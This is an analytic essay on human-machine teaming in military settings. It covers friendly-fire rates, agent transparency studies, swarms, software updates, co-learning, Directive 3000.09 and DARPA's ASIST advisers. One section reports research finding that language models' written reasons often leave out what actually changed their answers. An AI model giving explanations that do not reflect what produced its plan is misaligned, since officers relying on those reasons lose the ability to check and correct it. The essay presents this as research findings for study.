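Investigators study operations that went wrong, so their findings cannot show how often the same people and machines got things right. The Patriot figures come closest to giving a rate. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one in 20,000. But the Defense Science Board's summary describes firings at only 11 targets, nine missiles and the two aircraft, so nearly one target in five was friendly. The rate per flight is relevant to a pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly, while the rate per target is relevant to an operator deciding whether to fire.

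More than 30 American warships took part in the Navy's sustained combat operations in the region. No one has published a count of the jets their crews correctly identified, including when IFF was faulty, or of the times one sailor's doubt stopped another from firing. Counting accidents also misses bad decisions that happened to do no harm. For example, Gettysburg's crew fired at two friendly jets but destroyed only one, because the second missile narrowly missed.

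The total number of wrong targets in the Iran campaign is unknown. The UN mission also judged a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd to be a war crime, while Central Command denied launching any strikes into that city that day. If Minab and Lamerd were the only mistakes among 1,000 targets, the error rate would be 0.2%, but nobody outside the military has checked all the others. Without a comparable figure for lists that people compiled by hand, we cannot tell whether Maven made such errors more or less common. Even a lower error rate could mean more deaths. If software halved the share of wrong targets but let commanders strike four times as many targets, they would hit twice as many wrong ones.

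## How can people understand what a machine is doing and will do next?

The Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. They may have found the program easy to use without knowing what it didn't check. People who work with a machine may need to predict what it will do next, understand why it acted as it did, or know when it will fail. A display can help with one of these but not the others.

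### Prediction without explanation

Suppose the drone operator has noticed that her aircraft turns back whenever it reaches a certain river. It has done so on twenty flights, so she arranges for a colleague's aircraft to take over there. She can predict the turn almost perfectly without knowing its cause. Somebody may have entered a boundary in the mission file, or the software may be reacting to a weak radio signal.

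The difference matters to her only once another unit sends up a relay aircraft that strengthens the signal. If the boundary was the cause, her aircraft will still turn back, but if the weak signal was the cause, her aircraft will cross the river, perhaps into airspace where friendly air defences aren't expecting it.

People can also know when a machine fails without knowing why. A test report might show that the recognition program often mistakes buses for trucks at dusk. The operator then knows when to check its labels, even if the engineers can't tell which features of the picture cause the mistake. Conversely, an engineer might understand every step of the program's calculation and still be unable to list the scenes in which it will fail.

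How much a person needs to understand about a machine depends on their job. A pilot who shares airspace with a drone mostly needs to predict its path. An officer who has to approve a machine's plan benefits more from knowing the reasons behind it, because one of them may be false.

### The transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposes a model of what an interface should show about an intelligent agent, meaning software that pursues goals with some independence. The model is based partly on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At level 1, the interface shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. At level 2, it shows the agent's reasoning and the constraints on its plan. At level 3, it shows the agent's projection of what will happen, how uncertain that projection is, and how likely the plan is to succeed.

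If the operator's aircraft is following trucks towards a bridge again, its messages might read:

| Level | Content | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state and plan | "Following three trucks north. At 14:22 the aircraft will leave them and fly ahead to the bridge." |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Trees hide the last 4 km of road from the camera. The bridge is in the open." |
| 3 | Projection and uncertainty | "Trucks should reach the bridge between 14:28 and 14:34. Chance of finding them again: about 8 in 10." |

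In Endsley's account, projection builds on comprehension, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects of transparency, so an operator may not need all of them. One who has only a few seconds to decide might manage with just the plan and the projected outcome.

If she skipped the reasons, though, she could miss a mistake. If she knows that a fire burned those trees down last week, the level 2 message would show her that the aircraft is about to lose sight of the trucks for eight minutes because its map is old. The other two messages would give her no reason to object.

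The level 3 message is useful only if its figures are accurate. Over many such messages, the camera should find the trucks again about eight times in ten. If it finds them only half the time, the operator might have been better off without the figure.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Understanding the aircraft's plan won't help the operator much if she can't change it. Fout and Ploski (2018), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, include the need to change a machine's plan in their study of how a robot in a small Marine unit could work with higher headquarters. They use three requirements that Matthew Johnson set out in 2014.

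Observability means that teammates can see the relevant parts of each other's status and of what each knows about the team, task and surroundings. Predictability means that each teammate's actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when planning their own. Directability means that teammates can influence each other's behaviour through orders, suggestions and warnings.

Johnson's requirements apply to both the operator and the software. The operator should be able to see that the aircraft is about to leave the trucks, and the software should have access to the promise she has just made to give the infantry continuous video. If the software warned her that its plan would break this promise, that would also count as directability, because the warning could change what she does.

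Poor observability can waste a lot of time. Fout and Ploski cite a 2003 study of search-and-rescue robots by Casper and Murphy, who attributed the loss of 54% of working time to missing information about the robot's state. For directability, Fout and Ploski draw on Goodrich's advice to let people specify the result they want. For example, an operator who needs more height should be able to enter the new altitude and let the software work out the climb.

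The transparency model covers most of observability and predictability, but it does not ensure directability, because a perfectly transparent machine could still fail to follow any instruction. Directability also has drawbacks, since an operator who keeps adjusting the aircraft's route makes its movements harder for everyone else to predict.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Transparency should help people accept a machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers call it misuse when a person accepts bad advice and disuse when a person rejects good advice. People can also reject bad advice and then choose something no better.

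The aim of transparency is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the machine is. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. If it reveals that a machine is unreliable, people should trust the machine less.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model in a simulation. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and an agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. The missions were simplified from those in IMPACT, an American military project in which one person defends a base with air, ground and naval vehicles.

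In the study described in *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), each participant completed 24 scenarios: eight with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. Alerts to participants supported the agent's preferred plan in 63% of the scenarios and the alternative in the other 37%. A participant who ignored the alerts and always accepted the preferred plan would therefore have been right in about 15 of the 24 scenarios.

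Participants made better choices as transparency increased, with less misuse and disuse of the agent at the two higher levels. They also trusted it more when they saw all three levels. Neither workload nor response time rose. Barnes and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much a commander would gain.

The fall in both misuse and disuse is the most persuasive part of the result. If people had only become more willing to follow the agent, disuse would have fallen but misuse would have risen. However, the experiment added the levels in a fixed order and had no condition with levels 1 and 3 alone, so it can't show whether a hurried operator could safely do without the reasons given at level 2.

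The third level also combined predictions with uncertainty. In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues separated the two by comparing plans and reasons alone, with predictions added, and with both predictions and uncertainty added. According to Barnes and colleagues, adding uncertainty improved performance, most clearly by helping participants reject the agent's plan when the alternative was right. Correct acceptances also tended to increase. Trust ratings did not rise significantly, but that is not a problem if people were making better choices.

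The results were different for a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad. In one experiment, giving people the robot's reasons increased their trust, but adding information about its uncertainty did not increase trust further. In the next, giving people the robot's predictions improved both trust and situation awareness, and uncertainty information again did not help. One possible explanation is that uncertainty information helps most when people are choosing between two plans. Someone who is only watching a robot may have little use for knowing that it is 70% sure of its route.

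### Explaining a detour

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that helps one person manage several robots. Participants supervised a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone while looking out for threats. When something might have happened on the route ahead, RoboLeader recommended a detour. Some of its recommendations were wrong, so accepting a bad detour was a sign of complacency.

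Each participant worked with only one of three levels of explanation. In the first experiment, participants received information about events on their current route but not on the detour. Those who could see RoboLeader's reasoning were less complacent. Further information that made the situation ambiguous brought complacency back, worsened performance, and made trust match the agent's reliability less well.

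In the second experiment, participants could see information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasoning now had little effect on complacency. The ambiguous information still seemed harmful, since people who received it decided faster and performed worse.

It makes sense that reasons matter more to people who can't see the alternative for themselves. Participants in the first experiment had little else to judge the detour by, while those in the second could compare the routes directly. However, the two experiments used separate groups of people, and individual differences markedly influenced the results of the second. Barnes and colleagues report that gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's attention mattered throughout the RoboLeader research. They recommend fitting training and displays to the person.

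A short decision time also does not necessarily indicate a good decision. A participant could save time by giving up on ambiguous information and accepting the recommendation, and an evaluation that measured only speed would have counted this as an improvement.

Transparency may also not help with every kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on the automation of an industrial plant. Transparency helped in the first two, where the automation worked on individual components, but not in the third, where the automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays. Command software that carries out a sequence of steps looks more like the third case. The IMPACT and RoboLeader results are encouraging, but the agents in those experiments mostly gave people a choice to make at a clear moment.

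### Does more disclosure overload people?

Chen and colleagues predicted that workload would rise with the amount of information on the display. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, objects to indiscriminate disclosure for the same reason. Under combat time pressure, a pilot may get more from a recommendation with a brief reason, a confidence level and the next action than from a full explanation. This is a proposal to test, and Midwood has no data on it yet.

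Mercado and colleagues found that greater transparency did not increase workload, and *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which draws on two studies, also concludes that it need not. A good display can reduce the operator's work, for example by calculating a plan's chances of success.

The participants in these simulations had a limited set of plans to consider. In a real headquarters, an officer might be reading the agent's reasons while listening to two radios and answering a general's question. RoboLeader's operators had more to do at once, and they did worse with the extra information even though they spent less time on their decisions. They seem to have had trouble because they couldn't tell what the information implied. For instance, an operator who is told that a report is two hours old can only guess what that implies unless she knows how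 quickly such reports go out of date.

Designers can also make the same facts easier to read. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which the vehicles that could reach a target soonest have the largest icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. But another design put five kinds of evidence about trust into one icon, and Chen and colleagues point out that users would have to memorise too many combinations of colour and position, some of them nearly identical.

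Uncertainty is particularly hard to show well. An increase in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks large. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities. By that standard, the arrival window in the operator's message is better than "8 in 10".

They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success rather than of failure, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is presented as a loss. This may steady people's decisions, but it could make failure easy to forget. A staff that approves twenty plans with a 95% chance of success should expect one to fail.

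### Swarms

The operator of a swarm can't read a message from every vehicle. Barnes and colleagues describe one way to reduce the load, in which supervisory agents each manage a group of robots and report to the operator. The operator then depends on the agents' summaries, and somebody has to choose what the summaries leave out.

Suppose forty drones are searching a valley for the trucks, and a gauge shows that their average battery charge is 50%. Every drone might be half charged, or twenty might be at 90% and twenty at 10%, in which case half the swarm is about to land. The display therefore needs to show the spread as well as the average, and highlight the drones that need attention.

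The operator may know that the drones will finish searching the valley by 15:00 but not which of them will cover the eastern slope. This makes faults harder to recognise. If a single aircraft flew away from the trucks, she would suspect a problem, but a drone in a swarm may be moving off to fill a gap or relay a signal. She can't tell from its path alone whether it is doing what the group requires.

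The shaded map could also mislead her by hiding a failure that all the drones share. If all forty run the same recognition program and it cannot detect trucks under camouflage nets, they can cover the whole valley and miss every truck hidden that way. The map would show where the cameras had pointed, but she might think it showed where there were no trucks. A label such as "searched for uncovered vehicles" would be clumsy but more accurate.

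Operators directing a swarm also need patience, because a new order may take time to spread from drone to drone. Until it does, the group can look disorganised. An operator who mistakes this for a failure to follow the order and sends a second one may prolong the disorder. The display should show which drones have received the order and when the group is expected to settle.

Some swarms will act too fast for an operator to correct individual mistakes. The National Academies committee doesn't expect people to step in before an error happens then, although they may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. To do this well, the operator needs to recognise a pattern of errors in the swarm, even if she never sees the first one.

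### Software that changes after training

A software update can invalidate what a crew has learned about a machine. Suppose the aircraft used to circle whenever it lost sight of the trucks, but after an update it flies ahead to the bridge. The new behaviour may be better, but an operator who trained on the old version could think the aircraft has malfunctioned and take manual control at a critical moment.

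A software update can make the team less accurate even when it makes the software more accurate. In a hypothetical example, the old recognition program mislabels 10 of every 100 vehicles. The crew has learned that most of the errors involve buses at dusk, so it catches 8 and misses 2. The new program mislabels only 5, but these are farm vehicles in bright sunlight, which the crew doesn't think to check. If the crew catches 1 of these errors, it misses 4, twice as many as before.

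The crew would presumably learn the new pattern in time but would make avoidable mistakes until then. An average accuracy figure in the release notes wouldn't help much, because the operator needs to know which situations the program handles differently after the update, including any it handles worse. The display should also show the software version. After Minab, Palantir reportedly added a function to Maven that flags inconsistent intelligence, and an officer would need to know whether his version has it.

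Software that keeps learning during a mission is even harder for a crew to understand, because there may be no single moment when they can retrain. The National Academies committee asks for research on how people can maintain awareness of both learning and static systems. Midwood is more restrictive, arguing that adapting a system to an individual pilot does not justify letting it learn during operations without validation. One compromise would be to collect data in flight, retrain the software on the ground, and test the new version with its crew before anyone depends on it. However, a known weakness would then remain for longer, and an enemy might exploit it.

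### People and machines learning together

Research on co-learning considers how people and AI systems can go through these changes together. The person learns how the system behaves, while the system adapts to the person and their corrections. In an experiment published in April 2025, van den Bosch and colleagues had people work with a robot on a simulated urban search-and-rescue task. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, report that structured co-learning improved people's understanding of the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

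The understanding may still have been useful. The person may have learned that the robot was slow at clearing rubble but been unable to make it faster. Learning also takes time that the team could have spent on the task, so the benefit might appear only on later missions. Still, the result is a reason to measure performance separately rather than assume that understanding improves it.

Maathuis and Cools built a mathematical model of co-learning for military use. It tracks quantities such as human expertise, the AI's competence, shared awareness and trust, each of which influences the others over time. In their example, a person and an AI agent assess whether a planned cyber attack on an air-defence network would do disproportionate harm to civilians. The AI's authority, *U*, changes at this rate:

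rate of change of *U* = 0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*

*T* is trust, *S* is shared awareness and *σ* is uncertainty about the environment. Their starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 give a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18, so authority rises at first. If uncertainty stays the same, authority begins to fall only when the combined contribution of trust and shared awareness drops below 0.0875.

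In the simulation, trust and the AI's authority rose for about 30 minutes, then trust collapsed and authority fell sharply. The proposed attack passed the proportionality test for only 44% of the planning period, so the planners would have had to delay it, change it or call it off.

No people took part in the simulation. Its results follow from the equations and the chosen numbers, so they are weak evidence of how officers would behave. At least one equation, the formula for trust, also needs clarification because it subtracts a quantity labelled EQ. If EQ stands for explanation quality, as one of the inputs suggests, better explanations would reduce trust, which is the opposite of what the accompanying text describes.

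Co-learning may also conflict with predictability. If the aircraft adapts to the day-shift operator, the night-shift operator takes over a machine that behaves differently from the one he remembers. To benefit from adaptation, the team would have to cover these changes in the handover, along with fuel and weather.

### When a language model gives its reasons

An agent built on a language model can produce a level 2 message explaining almost any plan. With a conventional route planner, a designer can often take the reasons for a plan, such as a fuel limit that ruled out a route, from the calculation. A language model generates its explanation as text, which may not describe what produced the plan.

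Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the reasons a model gives for its answers are informative but incomplete. In some experiments, researchers added a hint to a question and compared the model's answers with and without it. When the hint changed the answer, the model's written reasoning often didn't mention it. Written reasoning seems to be a better guide to what caused an answer when the task is too hard for the model to complete without writing out its reasoning, but even then it isn't dependable.

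Suppose a planning agent recommends the western road and gives bad weather in the east as its reason. An officer can check the forecast, and if the weather is bad, he has a good argument for the western road, whatever caused the agent to choose it. But he can't safely conclude that the agent will choose the eastern road once the weather clears. It might have picked the western one because that option came first in its instructions.

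Testers can check this beforehand by changing only the forecast, just as they would change an altitude limit to see whether the planned route rises. A staff officer won't have time for this during a battle, but he can check the agent's reasons against the original reports.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Barnes and colleagues quote the 2012 text, which required an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. The January 2023 revision kept these requirements in substance.

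The 2023 version also requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes with it. The services must review this training periodically. If a system changes after its initial operational testing, it must be tested again to make sure its critical safety features still work.

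In the transparency model, feedback on status is level 1 information. The interface requirements don't explicitly cover the system's reasons or its projections, so a display could meet them and still leave the operator unsure what the weapon will do next. The training requirement goes further, because understanding a system's limitations includes knowing when it is likely to fail. But the directive is about weapons, so many of the planning programs that staffs use to compare options or compile target lists fall outside it.

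Retesting an updated weapon also doesn't show that its crew understands the update. A unit could check this with little effort in a simulator. Before the exercise, each operator would write down what they expect the system to do if it loses its link or encounters an object it can't classify. The instructor would then create both situations.

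## Can a machine share awareness, or only supply information?

Humr and colleagues argue that current machines cannot share awareness with people, however much information they supply. Other researchers set a lower standard, which is whether a machine keeps track of the situation and its teammates' needs and acts on both. An instructor can test how well operators understand a weapon system by having them write down, in a simulator, what it will do if it loses its link, but this doesn't show whether the machine shares any awareness with them.

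### Situations theory

Humr and colleagues build on situations theory, which distinguishes between reality, a person's domain of awareness and their perspective. Reality is everything that is happening. When a problem arises, an officer attends to part of reality, which is her domain of awareness. If trucks are heading for a bridge, this might include the trucks' position, the road and the bridge's load limit. Her domain of awareness grows as she finds information, shrinks as she discards some, and becomes less accurate if she stops updating it. Her perspective is the understanding of the situation she forms within that domain. She might think the trucks are carrying refugees, for example. Her perspective then influences what she looks for next.

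A commander can go wrong by having too little information, and sending an aircraft for another look helps with that. She can also misread the information she has, in which case it helps to compare the reports already on her desk.

Humr and colleagues add a counterfactual domain, made up of the alternatives she can imagine. She uses it to test her mental models, choose between possible futures, and reason about causes. If the bridge collapses under the trucks, she and an engineer will agree that it has collapsed. But if she thinks it would have held lighter trucks and he thinks the flooded river would have brought it down anyway, they disagree about the cause and will probably disagree about whether the next bridge is safe.

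For Humr and colleagues, sharing awareness means building up a domain of awareness by taking part in a situation with "equal comprehension, risks, and goals". This standard is far stricter than that of the distributed account, which requires only compatible understanding. They argue that machines fall short because they have too few possible responses, cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, and have no stake in the outcome. They expect that this gap cannot be bridged in the near future.

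### Too few responses

Under the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances it must deal with. Humr and colleagues point out that an autonomous aircraft has only a few sensors and a few ways to act. People may not know which inputs it is using, so they cannot tell how it will respond. If its output goes into a common operational picture, its filters may remove something important before anyone sees it. People can redirect the aircraft, but this takes time and may set off behaviour that they also have to handle.

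However, the law applies to whatever has to cope with the disturbances, which here is usually the whole team. If eight kinds of trouble can occur on a flight, and the software can handle five and the operator the other three, the team can handle all eight, although neither could alone. This works only if the software passes the other three to the operator. If jamming is one of them, and the software mistakes it for ordinary interference and applies its usual remedy, the operator doesn't get the chance to respond.

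People have limited variety too. The photographer in a drone crew cannot fly the aircraft, but she can share awareness of the next target with the pilot. Humr and colleagues also say that shared awareness is not genuinely possible when people depend on technology that cannot capture the complexity of their surroundings. This would rule out many cases, including F-15 pilots with Link 16, who saw distant opponents only as symbols on a screen. It would be odd to deny that two of these pilots could share awareness of where those opponents were.

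Limited variety therefore makes a machine's awareness narrow, but not impossible to share. The narrowness does the most harm when the machine is the team's only source of information. For example, if all the drones in a swarm miss trucks under camouflage nets and nobody else is looking, the operator cannot supply the missing variety.

### What would have happened otherwise

In 2018, Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie described causal reasoning as a ladder with three rungs, from lowest to highest: seeing that two things tend to go together, predicting what an action will cause, and imagining what would have happened if something had been different. Humr and colleagues rely on Pearl and Mackenzie's judgement that computers are still largely on the lowest rung.

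Autonomous vehicles can cause problems by repeating the same movements. One unmanned aircraft always took off from the same spot and gradually wore dents in the runway, until one day its programmed thrust could not move it out of them. Autonomous mining trucks followed their routes so exactly that they cut deep tracks in the road, which made it hard for other vehicles to use, and people had to program the trucks to vary their paths.

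These examples show machines repeating their actions without regard to the consequences, but they are weak evidence that machines cannot reason about alternatives. The designers could reason about alternatives, and they did not foresee the dents in the runway either. A planner that modeled runway wear might have predicted them.

Pearl himself devised a method that lets a computer answer questions on the top rung, provided that someone gives it a causal model. For example, the aircraft left three trucks at 14:22 to wait for them at the bridge, but they never arrived, and a patrol later found that they had turned off at 14:25. Would the aircraft have seen them turn if it had stayed? The program first uses what happened to fill in when and where the trucks turned, which it could not have known at the time. It then changes the decision so that the aircraft stays, and works out the result. The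 map shows that the turning lay under trees, so the camera would have missed it anyway. That answer depends on the map being accurate.

The more recent evidence is mixed. In the U.S. Air Force's DASH 3 trial of 2025, nearly all the options from the best planning tool counted as viable. This suggests that the software does more than notice patterns, although a program might produce good plans by imitating other good plans. The trial also tested planning for the future, not reasoning about how past events might have gone differently. Language models can discuss what might have happened, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 that their stated reasons are incomplete applies here too. An officer who asks such a model what it would have chosen in other circumstances may get a fluent but false answer.

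The 2018 judgement is now too broad, but a narrower worry remains about whether a machine will raise the right question without a prompt. The question needed to save the runway was not difficult, but somebody had to think of asking it. Gurney (2026) observes in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* that today's leading models still need prompting in a related task, reasoning about other people's minds.

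### A stake in the outcome

Humr and colleagues argue that people and machines would have to be part of the same "algedonic" loop to share awareness. Stafford Beer, a management theorist, used the word, from the Greek for pain and pleasure, for signals a system receives about how well or badly things are going for it. For example, a soldier under fire feels fear until the threat has gone, and the fear drives what he does. A machine faces no death, injury or punishment, so it cannot be part of the same loop as the soldier.

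Staff officers pose a difficulty for this argument. An officer at a headquarters hundreds of miles from the fighting does not face the same risks as the troops at the front, yet she may know where they are, what threatens them and what they are about to do. If shared awareness required equal risk, a general could rarely share awareness with a platoon.

Humr and colleagues could reply that she still has a stake. They allow the pain to be mental, and she could lose friends, her career or her peace of mind. She has also been frightened before, so she can imagine how frightened people will behave. They could add that distance weakens awareness. People who slept at Port Shuaiba might have given the soldiers' request for a counter-drone system a higher priority than the Army did.

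The reply is partly convincing, but it drops the requirement of equal risk. It also leaves open whether the Army misunderstood the danger at Port Shuaiba or understood it but had too few systems for every site that needed them. Danger also doesn't always improve awareness. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg had just come under attack when they fired on friendly jets.

Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, assume that AI agents, unlike people, do not set their own higher goals. They point out that employees do not simply follow their own motives at work either, because their goals have to fit those of the organisation. In both cases, the team has to align its members' goals. Gupta and colleagues also warn that an AI agent may have goals that serve its designers, such as profit, which is a different concern from having no stake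 at all.

Whether a machine can have an algedonic signal depends largely on what the signal is for. If it only has to steer behaviour, software can have something like it. The agents in the NeoCITIES emergency simulation learned from a numerical reward, although a reward used in training does not necessarily continue during a mission. If the signal has to hurt, the claim is about consciousness, and no test of how well a team works together could settle it. Researchers could at least test whether stakes matter among people by paying some staff according to how a distant patrol fares and others a flat rate, then comparing how well each group tracks the patrol's situation.

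### The functional account

On a functional account, a machine shares awareness of a fact with a teammate to the extent that it tracks the fact, tracks whether the teammate needs it and whether they already have it, and acts on what it tracks. This account does not depend on what the machine feels, if anything.

A drone crew whose altitude limit has just risen from 3,000 to 3,500 feet might have three programs. The first stores the new limit and shows it to anyone who asks. The second sends every change to everybody. The third compares the limit with the altitude the pilot has entered and warns him before he reaches the target, but only if his figure is wrong. The first two only supply information, while the third shares awareness of the limit in the functional sense, at least with the pilot.

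A critic might object that, on the functional account, even a simple altitude alarm shares awareness with its pilot. A defender can accept this, because the alarm shares very little: one fact, with one person, for one purpose. A more interesting measure is how well a machine adapts when people's needs change. If the photographer switches to a lens that works only below 3,200 feet, the new limit becomes relevant to her, but a program that warns only pilots will not tell her. To recognize that she needs to know the limit, software has to work out what would happen if nobody told her. Reasoning about alternatives therefore matters on the functional account too, but as something that machines can do more or less well.

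### Agent Teaming Situation Awareness

The Agent Teaming Situation Awareness framework, by Gao and colleagues, is a detailed version of this approach. They describe the person and the AI in the same terms. Each has a mental model that guides its actions, those actions change or sample the world, and the results revise the model.

The team has its own cycle, in which members form a "teaming understanding", use it to plan and divide up the work, and together exercise "teaming control" over the world. Gao and colleagues call the link between individual and team the transactive part, which consists of whatever members pass to each other. An AI can know a great deal but contribute nothing to the team if none of that knowledge reaches the other members.

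Teaming understanding covers the team, the task and communication. Communication is easy to overlook, and Gao and colleagues illustrate it with a car that drives itself while the driver watches a film. The driver and the software have matching information about who is driving and where they are going. But the software has no record that the driver's eyes and ears are busy, so he misses its warning about a hazard. By the time he notices, the software may already have a projection of what will happen next, which it has to convey to him through a display or a voice. Even after he takes the wheel, the two share control for a while because he needs time to regain awareness of the situation.

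The software in this example tracks the road well but the driver poorly. An officer absorbed in a radio call could miss a planning program's alert in the same way. Making the alert louder would help less than having the software detect the call and either wait for a pause or alert someone else.

Gao and colleagues think a member who mainly supports another may need less awareness, because attention takes effort. They also want people to keep the final decision.

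The framework adopts the idea that members' awareness should be compatible rather than identical, yet it also calls for "consensus" on the team, the task and communication without specifying how much agreement is enough. Gao and colleagues claim that performance will not suffer as long as the team maintains teaming understanding and teaming control. The claim could become true by definition unless researchers measure these two separately from performance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such measures, and experiments to validate the framework, are still to come.

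### Can software model its teammates?

DARPA's ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) tested part of the functional account. From 2019, it funded software with a machine version of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others and predict what they will do. A classic test uses a story about two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will predict that she will look for it in the basket.

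In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) built a team search task in the computer game Minecraft. Sixty-four teams of three searched a building for casualties and left marker blocks to show each other what was in each room. One player in each team had a legend that swapped the meanings of the "no victim" and "regular victim" markers. That player might therefore enter an empty room after misreading a teammate's "no victim" marker as "regular victim".

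Programs from six research groups observed the players and had to infer which legend and map each player had, and predict whether a player would enter a room after seeing a teammate's marker. All six did better than chance, but none reliably beat the others, and human observers did better than the software. So even in 2021, software could to some degree represent a person's belief that it had reason to treat as false, and predict what that person would do. But the game allowed only a few misunderstandings, and many more are possible in a real headquarters.

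### Does the software's advice help?

In ASIST's third study, the programs gave advice. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) analysed 2,067 messages from 232 missions, about nine per mission, in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*. With one adviser, teams tended to score higher when they received a larger share of messages about sharing information (a correlation of 0.54) and lower when they received more encouragement (−0.56). The most common encouraging message was "Keep going! Do your best teamwork".

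These correlations come from about 14 teams per adviser, and Bendell and colleagues warn that their analysis was exploratory and used a lenient threshold for significance, which makes false positives more likely. Cause and effect could also be reversed. With another adviser, teams that received more advice about markers placed fewer of them. The advice might have discouraged them, but an adviser would also send more of it to a team that was neglecting its markers. Similarly, teams may have received more encouragement because they were struggling.

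In a later analysis, *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) sorted the conversations of 111 teams from this study into eight patterns and ranked the patterns by the teams' average scores, which ranged from 635 to 421. They also tracked how teams moved between patterns during a mission. With each of the six AI advisers, these movements differed significantly from those of teams without an adviser. Teams with a human adviser showed no significant difference, although the sample may have been too small to detect one.

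| Adviser | Moves to a better pattern | Moves to a worse pattern | Net change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC | 32.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Human | 30.7% | 25.2% | +5.5 |
| The other five AI advisers | 22.6% to 33.1% | 24.4% to 35.0% | −0.4 to −1.9 |

The AI advisers evidently changed how teams talked, but only the one from the University of Southern California (USC) had clearly more moves up than down, with 26 up and 16 down after 80 interventions. Its teams also tended to have weaker patterns, so they had more room to improve. Gurney and Pynadath, who co-wrote the analysis, had earlier co-written a paper on USC's adviser, which is another reason to want an independent check.

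Teams with no adviser moved from the worst pattern to the best in the fewest steps. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute this to good teams being unevenly allocated, and the unadvised teams did start out more often in the better patterns. But most of their evidence about team quality comes from conversations during the missions, which the advisers could have influenced, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of a poor adviser from that of a poor team.

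In ASIST's fourth study, two newer advisers, RITA and ATLAS, worked with teams disposing of bombs in Minecraft. Many bombs needed tools of three colours in the right order, but each player could carry only two colours. The advisers had only the information about the area that players had found. They looked for gaps in the team's shared knowledge and suggested ways to fill them, but did not tell players where to go. Players could answer only by choosing from prepared replies.

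*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) reports on 1,095 of these missions. Higher-scoring teams rated their own teamwork more highly, but they did not rate the adviser significantly differently. Players may not have thought of the adviser as part of the team, or may have been unable to tell whether it had helped. The analysis covers ratings, so it does not show whether the advice improved the results.

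### When is it worth modelling a mind?

Gurney thinks the ASIST tasks gave the advisers little opportunity to use theory of mind, because players could excel without much social interaction. But the organisers, Freeman and colleagues, had set out to create tasks in which players had to coordinate well to succeed.

Gurney argues that modelling teammates is worth the computing time only under some conditions, so the modest results may not show that it is useless. One condition is that people hold different information, since otherwise there is nothing to infer about what they believe. Complexity also matters, since in simulated negotiations, reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable settings but could do harm in simple ones. Gurney's model covers conflict between two parties, and he has not yet tested it in simulation.

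Gupta and colleagues treat theory of mind as necessary for collective intelligence in a group of people and machines. But the silent agents in NeoCITIES worked well with people using only the positions of vehicles and events. For many purposes, a record of what is on each officer's screen would be easier to produce and more accurate than a model of what that officer believes.

Freeman and colleagues suggest that a model of teammates would be most valuable when the training, talk and technology that teams use to coordinate are poor, because team members then have to rely more on guessing what the others think. For example, a vehicle that has lost its link cannot check what headquarters believes about its route. If its software inferred that headquarters still expected it on the original track, the vehicle could send a correction as soon as the link returned, before anything else.

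### Which design choices depend on the answer?

Many practical requirements are the same whether a program shares a pilot's awareness or only supplies figures. The pilot needs to see where an altitude limit came from and how old it is, and testers should change the limit and watch what happens to the route. Even a program with an excellent model of its teammates is no use as a check if it reads the same faulty database as they do.

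The answer affects where designers should direct their effort. If machines can only supply information, the money should go into displays and search tools, and people should keep track of what their colleagues need. If a machine is to do some of this tracking, it needs data about people's tasks, screens and workload. That data uses network capacity and would help an enemy learn what a headquarters had failed to notice.

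The case for requiring a person to approve a strike can rest on responsibility, without settling whether a machine can share awareness. U.S. Army doctrine already makes the commander responsible for what the force does, and that would still be so if a machine passed every functional test. Humr and colleagues' argument about stakes also suggests keeping the decision with people, because they have to live with the result.

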